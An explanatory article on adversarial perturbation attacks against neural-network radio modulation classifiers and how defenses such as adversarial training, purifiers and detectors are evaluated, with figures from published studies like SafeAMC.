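# Defenses and certified robustness for deep learning radio modulation classifiers

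## What is a modulation classifier, and what does defending one mean?

Automatic modulation classification (AMC) is the task of identifying a transmitter's modulation from received radio samples alone. Modulation is the rule by which a transmitter turns data into changes in the amplitude, phase or frequency of a radio wave. A cooperating receiver knows this rule in advance, but an AMC system has to infer it, either as a step towards demodulating the signal or to identify what is on the air. Many current systems do this with a neural network. An attacker can make the network output the wrong modulation by adding a small, calculated signal, called a perturbation, even when the perturbation is far weaker than the original signal. Defending a classifier means reducing the damage from such perturbations while keeping the classifier useful on ordinary signals.

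The uses of AMC include spectrum regulation, signals intelligence, electronic warfare and cognitive radio (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*). A cognitive radio adapts its transmissions to what it senses nearby. *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016) treats modulation recognition as a way for such a radio to tell broadcast stations, data networks and radars apart and avoid interfering with them.

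*A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) describes a military scenario in which one side eavesdrops on the other and needs to know the modulation to intercept messages. The side under surveillance adds a perturbation to its own transmissions to prevent this. "Attacker" means only whoever calculates the perturbation, so the attacker here is the party trying to keep its messages private, and the defender is the eavesdropper. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, make the case for both sides without choosing between them.

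### Signals as points on a plane

Two numbers describe a radio wave near its carrier frequency at any moment: the in-phase value (I), or cosine part, and the quadrature value (Q), or sine part. A receiver measures both at regular time steps, and each pair of measurements is an I/Q sample. On a plot with I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical axis, each sample is a point whose distance from the origin is the wave's amplitude and whose angle is its phase. A digital modulation such as those below uses only a fixed set of points, one for each symbol it can send. A plot of these points is called the modulation's constellation diagram.

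BPSK (binary phase-shift keying) has two points on opposite sides of the origin and carries one bit per symbol. QPSK has four points, a quarter-turn apart, and carries two bits. 16QAM (quadrature amplitude modulation) arranges 16 points in a square grid to carry four bits, and 64QAM arranges 64 to carry six. At the same average power, constellations with more points have less space between them. If the average power is 1, the distance between nearest neighbours is 2 for BPSK, 1.41 for QPSK, 0.63 for 16QAM and 0.31 for 64QAM. Noise scatters the received points into clouds, and as the noise increases, the clouds of 64QAM merge long before those of BPSK.

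Some classes are hard to separate even with little noise. The four points of QPSK are also points of 8PSK, which uses eight phases, so a short stretch of 8PSK that uses only those four looks exactly like QPSK. O'Shea and colleagues found that their best network confused the two at an SNR of 18 dB. Real samples also differ from the diagram because transmitters smooth the passage from one symbol to the next, the receiver's clock and oscillator drift, and reflections add delayed copies of the signal.

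Some older classifiers calculated how likely the samples were under each candidate modulation. This is optimal when the receiver knows the channel's statistics, but it always takes a lot of computation. Others reduced the signal to a few hand-picked statistics and used those to classify it. Deep networks instead learn directly from the I/Q samples.

### The two standard networks

The network receives a window of fixed length, most commonly 128 time steps, as a 2 × 128 array of 256 real numbers. At roughly eight samples per symbol, such a window holds 8 to 16 symbols, which is very little evidence for recognising a 64-point grid.

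Most experiments on attack and defense use one of two designs. One is VT-CNN2, a small convolutional network that goes back to a 2016 paper by O'Shea and colleagues. A convolutional layer slides short filters along the signal and records how strongly each filter responds at each position, much as a conventional receiver slides a template of a known symbol along the incoming wave. VT-CNN2 has two such layers, with 256 and 80 filters, followed by a layer of 256 neurons and an output layer with one value per modulation.

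The other design is the residual network, or ResNet, which O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2017) adapted to windows of 1,024 samples in *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*. Its distinguishing feature is the shortcut connection, which adds a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. Without shortcuts, adding layers eventually lowers accuracy. The 2017 ResNet stacks six groups of these blocks but has only about 236,000 adjustable weights. The design is still in use, and *Deep Learning for Multi-Antenna Modulation Recognition of Radio Signals* (2026) builds on a 56-layer ResNet. Researchers have since also used recurrent networks and transformers, which are covered in the survey by Huang and colleagues.

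### How a gradient becomes a perturbation

Training a classifier requires a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The training program calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient with respect to the input instead. For each I and Q value, this gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

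The simplest use of this gradient is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With x for the signal, y for its true class, θ for the weights and L for the loss, the perturbed signal is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Every value moves by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. With ε = 0.07, an I value of 0.52 with a gradient of +0.3 becomes 0.59, and a Q value of −0.80 with a gradient of −0.1 becomes −0.87.

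Such changes are harmless individually, but their effects add up. Suppose the correct class leads the second-highest class by a score of 0.6, and a unit change in any one of the 256 values shifts this lead by 0.05. FGSM moves every value by 0.07 in the direction that reduces the lead, so the lead shrinks by 0.07 × 0.05 × 256, or about 0.9, and the classifier picks the wrong class. Random noise that moves each value up or down by 0.07 has the same power, but its effects mostly cancel, and it typically shifts the lead by only 0.07 × 0.05 × √256, or about 0.06. The FGSM perturbation is therefore 16 times as effective as random noise, and this factor grows with the length of the window.

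The sum above treats the network as linear, which is only roughly true. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as repeated FGSM with a projection, which pulls any value that moves further than ε from its starting point back to the limit. They restarted PGD from many random points near each image and repeatedly reached nearly the same loss, so they conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better. Radio researchers use PGD too. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, run 20 steps of one-eighth of the limit each, and found FGSM slightly weaker than PGD against a VT-CNN2 variant.

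A variant common in radio work uses the full gradient, not just its signs, and scales it to a chosen energy. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) combines this variant with a search over all wrong classes for the one that takes the least energy to reach.

### Measuring the strength of an attack

An ε of 0.07 means nothing until one knows how strong the signal is, so radio papers state strength as a ratio of powers in decibels. A power ratio R equals 10 · log₁₀ R decibels. Three such ratios recur:

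- The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by natural noise power.
- The signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) is signal power divided by perturbation power, so a higher value means a weaker attack.
- The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is perturbation power divided by noise power, and in decibels PNR = SNR − SPR.

An SPR of 20 dB means the perturbation has 1% of the signal's power. If the SNR is 10 dB, the PNR is 10 − 20 = −10 dB, so the perturbation has a tenth of the noise's power.

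| SPR | Perturbation power, share of signal power | PNR at SNR 0 dB | PNR at SNR 10 dB | PNR at SNR 18 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 10% | −10 dB | 0 dB | 8 dB |
| 15 dB | 3.2% | −15 dB | −5 dB | 3 dB |
| 20 dB | 1% | −20 dB | −10 dB | −2 dB |
| 25 dB | 0.32% | −25 dB | −15 dB | −7 dB |

A perturbation with a given SPR can therefore be below the noise when the signal is weak and above it when the signal is strong. Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation nearly imperceptible when its PNR is 0 dB or less. At about that level, their white-box attack made VT-CNN2 misclassify every signal at all three SNRs they tested.

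Attacks and guarantees state their limits in two ways, and both also have to be related to power. The L2 norm of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared values, so an L2 limit caps total energy. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value, so an L-infinity limit of ε caps every I and Q value separately. For a window of d real numbers, the L2 norm is at most √d times the L-infinity norm. FGSM reaches that maximum because it moves every value by the full ε. With 256 numbers, a per-value limit of ε allows an L2 norm of up to 16ε. An L2 limit restricts individual values only loosely, because an attacker may concentrate the energy on a few samples.

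An FGSM perturbation changes both I and Q by ε, so its power per time step is 2ε². For a signal with a power of 1 and an SPR of 20 dB, 2ε² = 0.01 and ε ≈ 0.07, the value in the worked step. Over 128 time steps, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 1.1, compared with 11.3 for the signal. Over 1,024 time steps, ε and the SPR stay the same, but the perturbation's L2 norm rises to about 3.2. An L2 distance is therefore hard to interpret without the length and power of the window.

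### The two data sets, and why their averages look low

Most of the results come from two public datasets of synthetic signals. RML2016.10a contains 220,000 windows of 128 samples from 11 modulations, at SNRs from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. RML2018.01a contains more than 2.5 million windows of 1,024 samples from 24 modulations, at SNRs from −20 to 30 dB, and includes dense constellations such as 256QAM. According to Maroto and colleagues, the RML2016.10a windows labeled AM-SSB, an analog voice modulation, contain only noise.

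Many papers report a single accuracy averaged over all SNRs, which can look poor even without an attacker. The VT-CNN2 variant of Maroto and colleagues scores 58.6% on RML2016.10a and 45.2% on RML2018.01a. Half the signals in RML2016.10a are weaker than their noise. At the lowest SNRs, no classifier can do much better than guessing, which is right about 9% of the time with 11 classes and 4% with 24. For example, a network that is right 85% of the time on the stronger half of the signals and 30% on the weaker half would average 57.5%.

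O'Shea and colleagues report about 95% accuracy for the ResNet on 24 classes at high SNR, but *SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021) reports 60.8% for the same design, averaged over all SNRs in RML2018.01a. The 2016 paper that introduced the small network reports an unusually high 87.4% across all SNRs, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 50% that its classifiers reach at −6 dB. The sensible ceiling for a defended classifier is the undefended classifier's average accuracy on the same data, which is well below 100%.

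### Where the perturbation enters, and what the attacker knows

In the simplest experiment, the attacker adds the perturbation directly to the network's input, and nothing alters it afterwards. This worst case for the defender assumes the attacker has access to the receiver's internal processing. In a more realistic experiment, the attacker transmits the perturbation through a noisy channel, so they cannot know exactly what will arrive. Maroto and colleagues measured both cases using white-box PGD with a limit on each value of the perturbation. In the second case, they added random noise at an SNR of 20 dB after the perturbation. The table gives the accuracy of undefended classifiers, averaged over all SNRs.

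| Classifier and data | No attack | SPR 25 dB, at the input | SPR 20 dB, at the input | SPR 15 dB, at the input | SPR 20 dB, then noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 variant, RML2016.10a | 58.6% | 44.4% | 32.5% | 16.8% | 33.1% |
| VT-CNN2 variant, RML2018.01a | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet, RML2018.01a | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% | 25.1% |

The added noise helps the ResNet somewhat and the smaller network hardly at all. Heavier noise can help more, but not reliably. Flowers and colleagues found that, for a BPSK signal perturbed at an SPR of 10 dB, adding noise with half the perturbation's power restored the correct answer on average, but the same method failed on a QPSK example. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that strong noise makes universal perturbations, which an attacker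 calculates once and adds to every signal, ineffective, but does not stop PGD perturbations fitted to the individual signal.

A perturbation sent over the air also weakens and shifts in phase before it reaches the receiver. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) found that attacks succeed when they are designed to account for these channel effects and fail otherwise.

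The longer windows in RML2018.01a probably explain part of the drop from 32.5% to 5.1% between the two data sets for the same type of network, but RML2018.01a also has more classes. Flowers and colleagues trained three networks on five modulations, varying only the input size. The network with the longest window was the most accurate with almost no perturbation but the least accurate below an SPR of 15 dB, as expected if many small changes add up over a longer input.

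The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the attacker's position. A white-box attacker has the classifier's structure and weights and can calculate its gradient exactly. An attacker without them can attempt a transfer attack by training a substitute network, calculating a perturbation on it, and using that perturbation against the target. This often works because different networks trained on the same task tend to share weaknesses. Sadeghi and Larsson built a universal perturbation on a substitute with no convolutional layers, shifted it randomly in time, and found it about as damaging to VT-CNN2 as one calculated on VT-CNN2 itself.

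That parity holds between two universal perturbations, which are weaker than perturbations fitted to each signal. The image classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack withstood transfer attacks better than white-box attacks. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, their network kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks and 46% under the strongest white-box attacks.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

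Every defense is judged by clean accuracy, the share of unattacked signals that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly under an attack of a specified type and strength. On RML2018.01a, the undefended ResNet has a clean accuracy of 60.8% and a robust accuracy of 17.7% under a white-box PGD attack at the classifier's input with an SPR of 20 dB.

Both clean and robust accuracy are necessary because either is easy to obtain by sacrificing the other. A program that outputs "BPSK" for every signal is immune to all perturbations, but its clean and robust accuracy are both only about one in 24. Robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. It may fall with more PGD steps or against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the perturbation against the whole defended system. If a defense raises the ResNet's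 robust accuracy from 17.7% to 35%, its value depends on how much of the 60.8% clean accuracy remains and how strong the attack was.

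## What must a test include before a defense can be believed?

A test must include perturbations calculated against the defense itself. A common shortcut is to calculate them on the undefended classifier, then turn the defense on and report how much accuracy it recovers. This is a transfer attack, and it measures how well the defense works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

In the earlier example, the correct class leads by 0.6 and an FGSM perturbation cuts the lead by 0.9. Suppose the defender adds a filter that passes half of the frequency band, the classifier is equally sensitive to both halves, and the filter does not change the lead on a clean signal. The filter removes half of the perturbation's energy and half of its effect, so the lead shrinks by only 0.45 and the classifier is right again. An attacker who knows about the filter puts all the energy into the half that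 gets through. With the same total power, the lead now shrinks by 0.9/√2, or about 0.64, and the classifier is wrong. A test with only the original perturbation would suggest that the filter forces the attacker to use four times the power (6 dB) for the same effect, but the true figure is twice the power (3 dB).

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defense is justified only as a bare minimum. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. This allows random numbers drawn afresh for each signal, but not a fixed random vector added to every output, which an attacker can work out from a few queries. An attacker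 has fewer chances to query a receiver that only listens, but a defense that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an ignorant one, though not necessarily the reverse.

### Masked gradients

A defense can stop gradient attacks without making the classifier robust. In gradient masking, harmful perturbations still exist within the permitted size, but the gradient no longer leads to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed without proof that they resisted white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

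"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three reasons a defense may not give an attack useful gradients. Rounding and similar operations have a slope of zero almost everywhere. Random operations give a different gradient on every run. Long chains of repeated calculations can make the gradient shrink to almost zero or grow extremely large.

Thermometer encoding is an example of the first. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR10 under their own white-box attack, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. But perturbations transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%, a sign that the white-box attack was not working properly. Athalye and colleagues replaced the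 encoding's steps with a ramp when calculating gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which doesn't use the encoding, scored 47%. The encoding had apparently reduced robustness, because the network had trained against an attack too weak to improve it much.

Testing habits improved after this, but results improved less. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences. Nearly all came with some adaptive test, compared with about a third of defenses in 2018 and almost none in 2017. All thirteen still lost much of their claimed accuracy, and most added no robustness. The attacks needed no new techniques. Some of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one, and others maximized a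 loss that could rise without the attack succeeding. One PGD implementation omitted the step that takes the sign of the gradient. The error was noticeable because attacks using two standard losses, which usually give similar results, succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time.

### AutoAttack as a minimum

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) present AutoAttack, a test designed not to depend on the tester's skill. It runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, starting at twice the permitted perturbation and halving it when progress stalls. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per input.

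One of the PGD versions also replaces the usual loss. If a network multiplies all its class scores by 1,000, its answers stay the same, but the top class's probability gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The network then looks robust. The replacement loss is

−(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_w the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged.

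Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published image classifiers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, and it has more or less become one. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls its use an unwritten rule, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

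Passing AutoAttack is not enough, though. Tramèr and colleagues completely broke two defenses that AutoAttack had only partly broken, and AutoAttack cannot be applied directly to a system that rejects suspicious inputs. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches for an attack suited to each defense. On 10 of 24 defenses it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more successful perturbations than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues had language models write attacks on published defenses, and the best model of early 2025 broke 21% of the real ones.

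### What each kind of defense requires

To test a filter or denoiser g placed in front of a classifier f, the attacker needs the gradient of the whole pipeline, f(g(x)). A linear radio filter has an exact gradient that takes very little compute, so there is no reason to leave it out. If g includes rounding or another step without a usable gradient, the attacker can run the real g on the forward pass and treat it as the identity function on the backward pass, since a good denoiser changes a clean signal very little. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) and used it to cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, an image purifier, from a claimed 46% to 9%.

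BPDA computes gradients as if the defense returned its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this approximation works fairly well for averaging filters and image compression but much less well for diffusion purifiers, which add noise to the input and then remove it over many steps with a neural network. Diffusion purifiers change even clean inputs substantially, so surviving BPDA is very weak evidence that one is robust.

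Computing exact gradients through so many steps used to take too much memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoid this by saving each step's intermediate result and recalculating the steps one at a time during the backward pass. DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR10, measured with approximate gradients. With exact gradients, its accuracy fell to 45.69% using one purified copy per image and 42.75% using 50 copies. An energy-based purifier kept only 6% to 8%. Such tests can still take a lot of computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports about 2,000 GPU hours for a single experiment on a diffusion purifier, including training a second network to imitate the purifier.

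**Random defenses.** One random draw gives a misleading gradient, so the attacker averages over n draws at each step:

∇ₓ E_r[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x),

where r stands for the random numbers. The attacker does not know which numbers the defense will draw next, only how it draws them. One defense that Athalye and colleagues examined switched off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Averaging over ten draws took its CIFAR10 accuracy to 0%. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of a signal, comes with a guarantee that does not depend on any attack. But any accuracy claimed beyond the guarantee needs a test of this kind.

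If a defense includes a detector, a perturbation has to fool the classifier and avoid rejection. The attacker needs an objective that covers both, and a poor one weakens the attack. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defense with a separate detector for each class, which rejects an input if the detector for the predicted class gives a low score. The original test raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors at once. The new attack picked one wrong class, pushed the classifier towards it, and then raised only that class's detector score. It repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

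An earlier radio defense combined an adversarially retrained classifier with an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input and flags signals it reproduces badly. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* points out that this defense was tested with perturbations calculated on the classifier alone. The newer paper's attack alternates between the two parts. While the classifier is right, each step pushes it toward a wrong answer. When the classifier is wrong but the autoencoder still flags the signal, each step aims to reduce the reproduction error. The attack stops when the classifier is wrong and the autoencoder no longer flags the signal, or when it runs out of steps.

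If a defense has several networks vote, the attacker in the test should use the gradient of their combined output. This also applies when one network takes the signal's spectrum as input instead of its I/Q samples, because a Fourier transform is linear and easy to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues note that a combination of defenses is usually not much stronger than the strongest defense in it.

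Adversarial training doesn't change the classifier's structure, so standard attacks apply. But the network may have learned to resist only one particular attack, so the tester should use others, restart from several random points, and check that doubling the number of steps doesn't change the result.

### Warning signs in a results table

Most readers cannot rerun an attack, but they can check whether the published numbers are consistent with each other. The table below uses invented numbers for a defended classifier with 58% clean accuracy on 11 equally common modulations.

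| Attack | SPR 20 dB | SPR 15 dB | SPR 10 dB | SPR 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack from the undefended classifier | 46% | 38% | 31% | 22% |
| White-box FGSM | 49% | 45% | 42% | 40% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 54% | 54% | 53% | 53% |

These results point to masked gradients or a faulty attack, even though the paper might claim 54% robust accuracy under PGD at 15 dB, only four points below clean accuracy. PGD should do more damage than FGSM, but here it does less. Accuracy under PGD also hardly changes between 20 dB and 0 dB, although the perturbation's power rises a hundredfold. And the transfer attack, which uses no knowledge of the defense, lowers accuracy more than either attack that uses full knowledge of it.

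The last column shows that all three attacks are far from the best one available. At 0 dB the perturbation is as strong as the signal, so an attacker who knows the signal can cancel it completely. Every window then looks the same, and no classifier can be right more than one time in 11, or 9%.

The lowest figure in the 15 dB column, 38%, is a fairer estimate of robust accuracy, but even that may be too high. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If FGSM fools the model on a further 5% of all signals, ones that the transfer attack missed, robust accuracy is 33%. According to Athalye and colleagues, another sign of obfuscated gradients is that random sampling finds successful perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.

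Published results have these problems too. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, report that their purifier keeps 59.39% accuracy on CIFAR10 under PGD but 77.35% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so it should do more damage. It does for an adversarially trained network in the same comparison, which keeps 65.93% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that such purifiers are hard to evaluate because their gradients are hard to calculate accurately. The 59.39% is best read as an upper limit on the purifier's accuracy under attack. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) flags two other image defenses because attacks without gradients did more damage to them than AutoAttack did.

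A defense can show none of the warning signs of gradient obfuscation and still fail. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied one such defense, which adds random noise inside the network. Under ordinary PGD, one version raised an image classifier's accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy was 44.50%, lower than without the noise. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) likewise warns that a test can overestimate robustness even when it follows the published guidelines, and lists six ways the attack's search can fail.

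The record since 2018 justifies much suspicion of proposed defenses. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks then break them. It names adversarial training and randomized smoothing as the exceptions, though both have serious limitations.

### Radio perturbations designed to resist removal

In radio, the attacker can also adapt to a defender who tries to subtract the perturbation. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, consider a jammer that does not know the signal it will hit and cannot match its phase, so it needs a universal perturbation. If the jammer always sends the same one, the defender can estimate and remove it.

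Their attacker instead trains a generator, a small network that turns random numbers into a new perturbation each time. Training maximizes the target's loss over many signals while keeping the power under a limit and rotating each perturbation by a random phase. Two optional terms make the attack harder to counter. One rewards differences among the perturbations. The other uses a second network, a discriminator, trained to distinguish the perturbations from Gaussian noise, and rewards the generator when the discriminator misclassifies them.

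The countermeasures were adversarial training on generated perturbations and subtraction of an estimated perturbation. Bahramali and colleagues considered three levels of knowledge for the defender:

- An ad hoc defender does not know about the generator. This defender sends 10,000 known pilot signals, subtracts them from what arrives, and averages the remainders.
- A structure-aware defender knows the generator's design and trains a copy on the same data.
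- A perfectly informed defender also has the generator's weights, which the paper considers unlikely.

The modulation classification experiment used RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB and a VT-CNN2-type network. Without a defense, the perturbation generator did no better than a single fixed perturbation. With subtraction as the defense, the fixed perturbation lowered accuracy only from 69% to 67%, while the generator lowered it to 23%, even against a structure-aware defender. Adversarial training also worked better against the fixed perturbation than against the generator. A test with only the fixed perturbation would have made subtraction look like a nearly perfect defense.

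The paper compares the three defenders on a different system, a radio link whose transmitter and receiver are both neural networks, at an SPR of 6 dB. The ad hoc defender reduced the damage by averaging, but this stopped working when the attacker made the perturbations differ more. The structure-aware defender increased the damage. Subtracting the wrong perturbation would be expected to do this, because if the two are unrelated and equally strong, the total unwanted power doubles. The perfectly informed defender removed the effect entirely. That result is a little puzzling, since the defender cannot tell from the weights which random numbers the attacker used. It may mean that the generator's outputs were still rather alike.

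Bahramali and colleagues measured detectability on the same link using the discriminator's F1 score, which combines how many perturbations it catches with how often its alarms are right. They treat a score of 0.5 as guessing. Lowering the F1 score from nearly 1 to 0.61 weakened the attack slightly. Lowering it to 0.53 made the attack much weaker, though still harmful.

The ad hoc defense has a further problem for AMC, which normally has no cooperating transmitter to send pilot signals.

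## How much robustness does adversarial training buy?

Adversarial training trains the classifier on perturbed signals so that it learns to classify them correctly. It changes the network's weights but not its structure or speed. On RML2018.01a, it raised a ResNet's accuracy from 17.7% to 32.5% under a white-box attack at an SPR of 20 dB, but lowered its accuracy on clean signals from 60.8% to 36.1%.

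### The training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on clean signals. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much damage as the limit ε allows:

min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

Here N is the number of training signals, and δᵢ is the perturbation added to signal xᵢ, whose true class is yᵢ. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If ε is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

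Finding the exact inner maximum is impractical for networks of this size, so FGSM or PGD approximates it. For each small batch of training signals, the program takes four steps:

1. It calculates a perturbation for every signal in the batch, using the network's current weights.
2. It adds the perturbations and calculates the loss with the true classes.
3. It calculates the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights.
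4. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

Adversarial training calculates new perturbations on every pass through the training set, because old ones lose their effect as the network's weights change. A perturbation does more damage than random noise only because it moves each value in the harmful direction. Those directions depend on the weights, so an old perturbation becomes more like noise as training continues. A network trained on a stored set of perturbed signals would soon classify them correctly but could still be easy to fool with perturbations calculated on its new weights.

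Adversarial training with PGD is slow because each weight update needs extra gradient calculations, seven of them for seven-step PGD. *Adversarial Robust ViT-based Automatic Modulation Recognition in Practical Deep Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with ten-step PGD takes about 5.4 times the arithmetic of ordinary training, both for VT-CNN2 and for a transformer. A defender who wants to avoid retraining the classifier can try to clean the signal instead, for example with the generative denoiser in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples for Radio Signal Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026).

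A cheaper recipe calculates the perturbations once, on the undefended network, and mixes them into the training data in a fixed proportion. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, describe this version. Their loss is

γ L(θ, x, y) + (1 − γ) L(θ, x_adv, y),

where x_adv is the perturbed signal and γ = 0.5 gives clean and perturbed signals equal weight.

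Training on some clean signals and reusing old perturbations are separate decisions. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks in Radio Signal Classifications* (2025) describes a network that trains on both clean and perturbed signals but recalculates its PGD perturbations at every iteration. Including clean signals helps preserve accuracy on them. Reusing perturbations is riskier, because the network is then never trained against attacks that adapt to what it has learned.

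### What SafeAMC measured

In *SafeAMC*, Maroto and colleagues applied the full min-max procedure to the VT-CNN2 variant and the ResNet. They trained on a million signals from RML2018.01a using seven steps of PGD, each 0.36 times the limit, and tested with 20 steps, each 0.125 times the limit. Both sets of steps total about 2.5 times the limit, enough to move a value from one end of its permitted range to the other. The test attacker had the trained network's weights and therefore knew the whole defense.

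The table gives accuracy averaged over all SNRs, with the perturbation added directly to the classifier's input.

| Network | Training | No attack | SPR 25 dB | SPR 20 dB | SPR 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 variant | Ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2 variant | Adversarial, 20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| VT-CNN2 variant | Adversarial, 15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
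| ResNet | Ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet | Adversarial, 20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet | Adversarial, 15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

Adversarial training at 20 dB raises the ResNet's accuracy by 14.8 points under a 20 dB attack but lowers it by 24.7 points on clean signals, probably in part because the network stops relying on features that are informative but easy to perturb. The smaller network gains more under attack (20.0 points) and loses less on clean signals (8.0 points). After training, it is slightly more accurate than the ResNet on clean signals but still less robust.

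Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If the only goal is to classify as many signals correctly as possible, and every attack has an SPR of 20 dB, the adversarially trained ResNet beats the ordinary one only when the attacker perturbs more than about 63% of signals. For the VT-CNN2 variant, the break-even point is about 29%. A defender who mainly cares about a few signals that are likely to be attacked would accept lower average accuracy.

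Stronger training perturbations do not always give a more robust network. Training at 15 dB instead of the weaker 20 dB made the VT-CNN2 variant more robust at every attack strength tested, but it made the ResNet less robust at every strength, even against 15 dB attacks. Maroto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which they expect to be worse in more complex networks, and recommend tuning the training strength like any other setting. Under a 20 dB attack, the ResNet trained at 15 dB keeps 96% of its clean accuracy, compared with 90% for the one trained at 20 dB, but its clean accuracy is so low that it is still less accurate under attack.

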